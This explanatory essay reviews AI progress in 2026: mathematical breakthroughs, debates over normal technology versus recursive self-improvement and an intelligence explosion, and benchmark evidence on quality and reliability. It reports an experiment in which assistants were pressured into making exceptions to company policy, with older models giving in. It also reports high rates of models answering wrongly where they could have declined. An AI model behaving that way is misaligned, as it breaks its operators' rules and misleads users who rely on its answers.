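Cotra acknowledges choosing the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Some of the verdicts are judgement calls, and ten tasks are a small sample. Without similar lists from earlier years, the results also can't show whether AI is gaining functions faster or slower than it used to. They do count against the claim that AI has stopped gaining functions, since it became able to do at least two of the tasks, and probably more, between January and August.

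### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed more than any other field during the year. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI was "about the level of a contest problem" (Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). In February Lauren Williams, a professor at Harvard, similarly thought that AI was not yet good at creative leaps or at problems far outside the kinds people had already solved (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026).

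The first major exception came in May, with the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements that exceed this limit. OpenAI described it as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. The model used ordinary written-out reasoning, without mathematical software. Within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture.

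In July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain polynomial functions can be reversed and had been open since 1939. A few weeks later OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open mathematics problems. The computing to find the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

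Anthropic also reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is that certain points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. An employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem and left every mathematical choice to the model. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 further agents and raised the proven proportion to more than 66%.

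The next large result was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, about 10,000 agents running an OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that solutions can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising the proof in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using AI to work towards the same result, and OpenAI denied that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent had influenced the outcome.

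On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given about 4,000 problems to a single model, which fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. On average, each result used about as much computing as three hours of the company's best public service, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

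One of the October results concerns how quickly a computer can multiply two square tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps grows roughly as a power of *n*, and the model lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by an extraordinary margin.

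On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (thezvi) quotes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge found the right setting for combining two quite different ideas and Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The Lean version of the proof is 17 million lines long. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof. Only weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the hypothesis, according to *AI biosecurity* (noahpinion).

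### Counting the solved problems

People solved famous problems before AI too, so a list of famous results doesn't show how unusual the year was. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems mentioned most often in research papers and counted how many were solved in each period. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any one of those years was four.

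Ranking problems by mentions means nobody has to judge which ones matter, a judgement that could easily favour the problems AI had just solved. But it measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. The total of 32 also combines proofs that AI found alone with proofs by people who relied heavily on AI, so it does not show what AI can do unaided. Leech and colleagues also report that the October release included proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems, but AI models drew up that ranking.

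djbinder also used the results to check whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, as the unit distance and Jacobian results might suggest. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and a computer can search through many cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October release.

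### Is this only better problem-solving?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that AI has gained a new function. Language models could already solve some mathematical problems in 2023, and perhaps they have only become much better at it.

One version of this reply is that AI succeeds through brute effort. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Olivia Buzek, who works on AI at the company, says a person could have solved the Jacobian conjecture and "the model tried more things". Her colleague Ambhi Ganesan adds that the best results come when skilled people steer the model. Steering clearly helped with the Riemann hypothesis. But the employee who set Claude to work in August had no mathematical training to steer it with, and most of the October solutions came from a single prompt.

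Persistence explains part of the unit distance result. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways of disproving the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. Few mathematicians had tried this, because most believed the conjecture was true. The proof also needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and it was so laborious that one person who had started along the same route gave up. Wiblin said in July that AI had not yet shown a flash of insight that nobody had had before, but also noted that human mathematicians mostly apply familiar tools to new problems.

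Later results make that limit harder to defend. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique in two of the October solutions. It replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. Sauer writes that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Although the technique was familiar, recognising that it would work on both problems was not routine. Alpöge was most impressed by a choice Claude made about the structure of the Riemann proof, and expected it to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

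Another objection is that AI may only solve problems that happen to suit it. The model produced no result for more than nine tenths of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October test, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company has not said which ones, so it is difficult to tell what the successes have in common. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence against the objection because, as thezvi notes, people had often named it in advance as a warning sign of very powerful AI.

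The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the task. AI could already solve mathematical problems by 2023 and has improved enormously since, but it gained a new function in 2026 if the task is described as settling questions that experts have tried and failed to answer.

The second description reflects a difference in the work itself as well as in its difficulty. Contestants at an olympiad know that each problem has a solution that a good student can find in a few hours. With an open problem, nobody knows whether the claim is true or whether existing methods are enough to settle it. Research therefore includes steps that a contest leaves out, such as deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample and which other fields to borrow from. It also produces new knowledge, which examiners don't get from a contest answer. Other mathematicians could use the unit distance proof,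 for example, to settle another question.

An even broader description, such as "answering text with text", would make the first ChatGPT and the Riemann proof examples of the same function. But then almost nothing a language model did could count as new, and the claim that AI has stopped gaining functions would no longer predict anything. Very narrow descriptions would make too much count as new, because each of the 372 October results could be its own function.

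The fairest descriptions are those people wrote before they knew the results. Cotra's list in January included a paper fit for a top journal, Williams in February described problems far outside the kinds already solved, and Lunt had predicted no important scientific breakthroughs. By any of these standards, AI gained a new function in 2026, although Cotra's task also required AI to write the paper well, and in August several people doubted that it could.

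If functions are counted by role, AI has gained none in mathematics, because it has not taken over everything a mathematician does. After the October release, thezvi wrote that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at proposing conjectures or at the final checking of proofs, though its checking must already be good, since mathematicians would otherwise have found many more errors. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *Slopocalypse* that what matters is new understanding, and that solving listed problems is only a proxy for it. The mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* likewise said that solving open problems was only one of their field's goals.

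The new function also doesn't give most people anything to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical application of the October results, but expects some of their ideas to have practical value once people understand them. Kling could therefore be right about having no new use for AI but wrong to suspect that its progress had stalled.

The choice of description matters most for what people expect AI to do next. A sceptic who calls the Riemann proof "better problem-solving" has to accept that better problem-solving can produce results that had eluded people for more than 150 years. A system that only improves at its existing functions may therefore still exceed familiar limits. After the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Timothy Gowers guessed in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that a model that could do this could also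 do "lots of other things". Cotra's list gives that guess only limited support, because in August, when AI was already solving research problems, there was no known case of it organising a children's party.

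## The view that progress is fast but the largest milestones are distant

Some people accept that AI gained new functions in 2026 but still expect its largest milestones, from AI that can do whole jobs to general-purpose robots, to be far off. Some of them think today's models could already transform the economy, but that existing businesses, laws and habits are holding them back. Others think the models still lack something essential, such as the ability to learn from experience.

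### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, attribute most of the delay to factors outside the models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society, but they take decades to do so, and people decide how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this view with the idea of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass people at almost everything.

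Narayanan explained the reasoning in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which describes four stages between a technical advance and its economic effects. Researchers improve the models, companies build products such as coding agents on top of them, early users learn what the products are good for, and whole organisations change how they work. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in software. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced their steam engines with electric generators, with little success. It took 40 years to work out that they could send power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around an assembly line.

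Unreliable models also slow adoption. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The two can differ because an agent that scores 70% might get the same 70% of tasks right every time, or might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

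Narayanan agrees, in one sense, with people who say that AGI is already here. Even if models stopped improving now, Narayanan would expect them to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as companies overcame the obstacles to using them. For the same reason, Narayanan doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. Even a drug invented by an AI that had designed its own successor would have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, before patients could use it.

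Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to the great discoveries in which someone connects two distant fields. Three months later, the mathematician Roman Sauer described AI solutions that did something similar. The economic forecast doesn't depend on this claim, since organisations have to change how they work whether or not their AI is creative.

That forecast is hard to test, however. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that once companies can delegate a decision to AI, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to decisions that AI can't yet make. Almost any advance in AI would fit that account. But Narayanan has also predicted that there will be no sudden break even if AI can do every task in most office jobs. That prediction would fail if AI reached that point and companies then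 quickly replaced most of their office staff.

### From delegating a task to an intelligence explosion

Anthropic published a chart showing how far it had automated its own work, and some readers took it as a sign that AI would soon improve itself so fast that it would far surpass people. In a short note in September 2026, Narayanan objected that people were confusing six different things. The table gives an example of each.

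| Stage | What it would look like at an AI company |
| --- | --- |
| Task delegation | A researcher gives an agent a bug to fix, then checks the result |
| Task automation | The agent fixes the bug and nobody needs to check |
| Process automation | AI does everything needed to turn an idea into a finished model |
| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner than they would have otherwise |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does the work that produces a better AI, which then does that work better still |
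| Intelligence explosion | Each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and AI soon far surpasses people |

Delegating a task to an agent saves time even if the agent sometimes fails, as long as checking its work is quicker than doing the task. Automating the task requires an agent reliable enough that nobody has to check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a collection of coding sessions in which developers kept only 44% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. The developers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

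To automate a whole process, AI must do both the individual tasks and the work between them. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify clearly, which would leave people with the essential parts that are hard to write down. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives an example from AI development. Models may soon write all the code, but it could be some time before one can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

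Software shows how much these remaining parts can matter. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Narayanan guesses that building was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI reduced that third to nothing, the other two thirds would remain, so a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much. This is consistent with a study of 100,000 developers, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The number of releases is a crude measure, though, because one release may contain far more than another.

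Even full automation speeds up progress only if the extra output is worth having. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he worries that researchers who use similar models will have similar ideas. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and its problems get harder over time. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has moved at a roughly constant pace throughout.

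Progress can also speed up before AI has automated the whole process, and this may already have happened. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of that at somewhat less than half.

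METR's estimate deserves some caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists other explanations people have offered, including a one-time jump and companies tuning their models to the measures. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, the gap between partial automation and faster progress is smaller than software companies' experience suggested, although Narayanan's distinctions still hold.

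Recursive self-improvement in the full sense also requires that no step depend on people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and states that the company has not reached this point. In the keynote, Narayanan warns that companies could apply the term to very different achievements. It could describe a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which would be nothing new, or a system that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

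An intelligence explosion also needs the cycle of improvement to get faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, analyses the most extreme version, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date. This can't happen if every generation of AI takes a year to build, because only a limited number of generations can exist by any given date. If instead the first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, the total never exceeds 24 months. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement from each would add up without limit. Real generations can't become infinitely short, but a few very short ones could still bring a great deal of progress in a year. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the present feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, and Nathan Lambert's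 *Lossy self-improvement* also rejects a fast take-off.

The argument is partly about what people should allow. Narayanan thinks that keeping people involved is essential to controlling AI, and he wants regulators to focus on research processes that would leave people out. Some of the expected delay therefore depends on companies and governments choosing to accept it.

### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues that the main obstacle is the models themselves. He describes how laboratories pay for special training environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they can't.

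Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and every worker does a hundred small tasks a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge. Custom training for each of these tasks would not be worth the effort, whereas a person can learn from a few words of correction and apply the lesson elsewhere.

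Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in common skills, such as using a browser, once for everybody. Patel's argument concerns skills that are specific to a company, a team or even a day. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the related point that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn as much as people do from limited data.

Patel therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. He calls the explanation that new technology spreads slowly "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, and that an AI with human abilities should fit in even faster, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because Narayanan counts the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers among the obstacles to using AI. An AI that learned on the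 job could pick up that knowledge, but laws that prohibit the use of AI would still apply to it.

One reader suggested that a company could get round the problem by running tens of thousands of agents that identify the skills they lack, build training for those skills and share the results. Each agent might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but the group could still learn a new job faster than a person would. This wouldn't work for everything, because some skills, such as winning a war, can't be practised 1,000 times at once.

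Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Revenue has grown much faster than he expected. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to reach a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year, although Hanson wrote in November that customer revenue had plateaued. AI seems to have become valuable to businesses sooner than Patel forecast, even though it still can't learn as people do.

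### Speed and distance

Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives a more general reason to expect a long wait. In *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, Newman rejects both the claim that AI has plateaued and the claim that AGI is near. Newman compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which moves fast but has a long way to go.

Newman thinks people underestimate how far off the largest milestones are because they test AI mainly on tasks that are easy to set and mark, such as a bar exam rather than the work of a legal career. Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold medals in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything else until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate, and can't react to either.

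The way earlier landmarks turned out gives this view some support. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson predicted that it would be just another benchmark, which proved correct.

But Newman cannot measure how far away the largest milestones are. One reader objected that several of the essay's examples, such as troubleshooting a team that performs badly, mostly require access to the team's messages. If AI speeds up AI research, reaching those milestones could also take much less time than the past pace of progress suggests.

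Patel no longer thinks the largest milestones are distant. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but still maintains that AI is worse than people at almost everything and can't replace a video editor. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has quick measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AI could therefore become very good at research first, and then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. A year earlier, Patel had found it very implausible that an AI that couldn't learn as a child does could discover how to build one that could.

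Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, replies that choosing the right things to measure is most of the work. Whoever is right, the argument from learning on the job no longer implies a long wait unless there is also reason to think that AI researchers, human or artificial, won't solve the problem soon.

### What coding agents showed

According to Wiblin, Patel's interviews had convinced many in the industry by October 2025 that AI couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance, such as becoming 100 times more reliable or learning continually. Two months later, Claude Code won programmers over, though Wiblin could see no progress on these obstacles.

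Making fewer mistakes at each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such projects (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents can often find and repair their mistakes. Still, a gain in quality can produce a new function without any new kind of ability.

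This is strong evidence against the claim that agents would be of little use until they could learn continually. It should also make people less confident that any other single obstacle is decisive. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because much of programming is verifiable and AI companies had made coding agents their highest priority. Outsiders also don't know what changed inside the laboratories, so the obstacles may have shrunk without their knowing.

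Later events fit Narayanan's view fairly well. Coding agents now write nearly all the code for many software teams, but they haven't taken over the engineer's whole role, so the teams still need engineers. Narayanan finds it unclear how much the teams' users have gained. When AI models ran a café and a shop in 2026, both lost money.

### Common ground with the levelling-off view

Kling and Ruthenis could accept much of this. The layer of developers that Kling says AI lacks resembles Narayanan's second stage, in which companies turn models into products. Ruthenis, like Narayanan, expects AI to improve most on tasks that a computer can check. Hanson similarly doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding alone would change society much in the near term, because AI has made little progress in most other jobs.

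The disagreement is about whether AI itself is slowing down. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards their thesis because of GPT-5 that they might not have understood it, since it doesn't require models to stop improving. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore a serious problem for the view that AI has stopped gaining functions, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis.

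Counting AI's functions by task can distinguish the two views, but counting them by role can't yet, since both views expect few roles to disappear soon. If AI has levelled off, the number of tasks it can do on a fixed list should stop growing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that number to keep rising for years before most workplaces looked very different. The list that Ajeya Cotra fixed in January supports their expectation, though it covers only ten tasks.

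## Whether quality is rising, and when it becomes a new function

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that AI does its existing tasks better each year, including people who think it is gaining no new functions. They are largely right, although some kinds of quality have risen much more than others. The coding agents of late 2025 also showed that higher quality can bring a new function, and simple arithmetic helps explain when this happens.

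### Professional tasks

The broadest test of quality in office work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI published in autumn 2025. It covers 44 occupations that account for a lot of wages and involve mostly digital work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

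The main scoring method is a blind comparison, in which an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of finished work without knowing which one a person made. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the team used this method on only 220 of the tasks. Experts could sometimes guess where the work came from because models have recognisable habits, and one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

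When GDPval came out, the best models beat the human professional about 40% of the time, according to Wiblin. Patwardhan and colleagues give 47.6% for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, but that figure includes ties. The ties probably explain the difference, since Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports wins both with and without them. By July 2026, Wiblin put the chance of a grader preferring the human answer to one from Claude Fable 5 at under 5%.

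People judged the work in 2025, but AI models judged the answers behind the 2026 figure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs a version of GDPval in which a rotating panel of frontier models picks the better of two pieces of work. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings. Under the usual Elo formula, a competitor rated *d* points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). In June the firm set human work at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, so the human work would have just under a 1% chance of being picked over the model's. Against GPT-5.5, which scored 1531, the chance would be about 4.5%.

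AI graders are imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. But random errors would push the score towards an even split, so they can't explain a result this lopsided. A systematic preference could explain more, for example if AI judges like the layouts AI models tend to produce. Wiblin thinks a human panel might well be less generous to the models, but notes that the AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier. That is decent evidence of a large improvement, although Artificial Analysis has also changed its judges since then.

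Some of the improvement came without a new model, from prompting GPT-5 to use an ability it already had. In 2025, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to turn its files into images and check the layout before submitting them. It then did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate against the human experts rose by five percentage points.

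GDPval now barely distinguishes the best systems from one another. In late November, the top six entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were within 36 points of one another, each with a margin of error above 20 points. The firm has since tied the scale to another AI model instead of human work, so these ratings can't measure how much AI's lead over people has grown since June.

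GDPval's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know, the model doesn't have to consult anyone, and GDPval excludes work that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. GDPval therefore measures how well models do a task once somebody has worked out what it is. Most of the rise since 2025 is in quality, because models could already produce the spreadsheets, slides and reports the tasks call for.

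### Code and facts

Programming looks less finished on stricter tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether the maintainers of real open-source projects would accept an AI's changes. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes Artificial Analysis' own run of the 132 tasks. Artificial Analysis grades each attempt using a set of tests and a list of criteria, some of which are "blocking". An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check or if the agent looked up the solution.

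*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in its comparison. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had come close to 100% well before that. Repairing a known fault so that the tests pass is easier than writing a change that a project's maintainers want to keep. FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show a trend, but its scores show that coding quality has room to rise.

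The results on facts are much less even. AA-Omniscience, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. A model earns points for a correct answer, loses points for a wrong one, and can decline to answer without gaining or losing any. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

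In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are leading models, and Carbon guesses more than Argon although it is generally stronger. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (March 2026) had already noted that more capable models tended to guess more often.

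Suppose two models each answer 60% of a user's questions correctly. On the remaining questions, the first gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and both otherwise decline to answer. The first therefore gives about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 72% of its answers are right, compared with 97% of the second's. A user could rely on the second model's answers for many purposes but would have to check nearly all of the first's. A model can therefore become fit for a new use by declining more of the questions it would get wrong, even if it answers no more questions correctly.

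Models can also be underconfident. On a web-search benchmark described in the same essay, researchers asked models to rate their confidence after each attempt. Older models were overconfident throughout. GPT-5.4 instead reported 25% confidence on tasks where it was right about 75% of the time.

### Better answers and right answers

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, distinguished two kinds of task in the January 2025 essay *Are better models better?* Some produce results that can be slightly better or worse, such as an illustration or a list of ideas for an advertising campaign. Others have a right answer, and an answer that is nearly right is still wrong. Evans asked ChatGPT how many people worked as lift operators in the United States in 1980, a figure recorded in the census, and it gave a wrong number even after Evans pointed it to the source.

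When quality is a matter of degree, every improvement helps, and there is seldom an obvious point when the model gains a new function. But if answers are either right or wrong and the user can't tell which are wrong, the user has to check them all. A model that is right 95% of the time then saves little more work than one that is right 90% of the time. The large saving comes when mistakes are so rare that checking is no longer worth the effort.

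*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes an experiment in which a simulated customer tried to talk an AI assistant into making exceptions to a company's policy. The previous generation of models gave in easily, but the four newest never did. Real customers will try things that the simulated one didn't. Still, a company could hardly let an assistant handle refunds alone if anyone could talk it into paying, so whether the company can use the assistant for that job depends on this improvement.

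Most work includes some things that can be done more or less well and others that are either right or wrong. The stage plan in GDPval can be more or less elegant, but if it leaves out the drummer's microphone, the band will discover the omission at the venue. Graders who rank whole pieces of work may still prefer an elegant plan with that mistake, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that the work is safe to use unchecked.

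The effort needed to check an answer matters as much as whether a right answer exists. Checking the number of lift operators requires somebody to find the census table, while a program's tests may run in seconds. If the check is quick and trustworthy, even an unreliable model can be useful, because it can try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five will succeed is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. This helps explain why programmers found a use for AI agents before people in most other professions did.

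### How reliability becomes reach

The reasoning behind the earlier example of a 100-step project also gives the length of project that an agent can manage. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins everything, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. To find the length it completes half the time, set *pⁿ* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

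*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. When errors are rare, this task length, *n*, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The table also gives the lengths for stricter success rates.

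| Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length of work it can do by ten. On a test of single steps, the same gain would look negligible, and people might conclude that progress had stopped. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a flattening benchmark that AI has little left to gain.

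Catching and fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. This may be part of why telling GPT-5 to look at its own pages helped. But an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and a failing test is easier to notice than a bad business decision.

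The table also shows why the same model can seem impressive to one user and useless to another. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step can finish a 693-step task half the time, but someone who needs 99% success can use it only for tasks of up to ten steps. A person who can discard failed attempts will therefore see a new function long before someone who can't.

### Testing the formula

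One way to test this reasoning is to use METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Ord (2025) replaced steps with minutes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

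Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered the prediction close enough, given the noisy data.

People fit the curve less well. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, but also that the figures might mix people of different ability.

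In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the overall scale, and *k* determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

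This matters a lot to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies about 37 seconds. Ord adds that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Nobody knows which curve is right, so the length of task that agents can do almost without fail is very uncertain.

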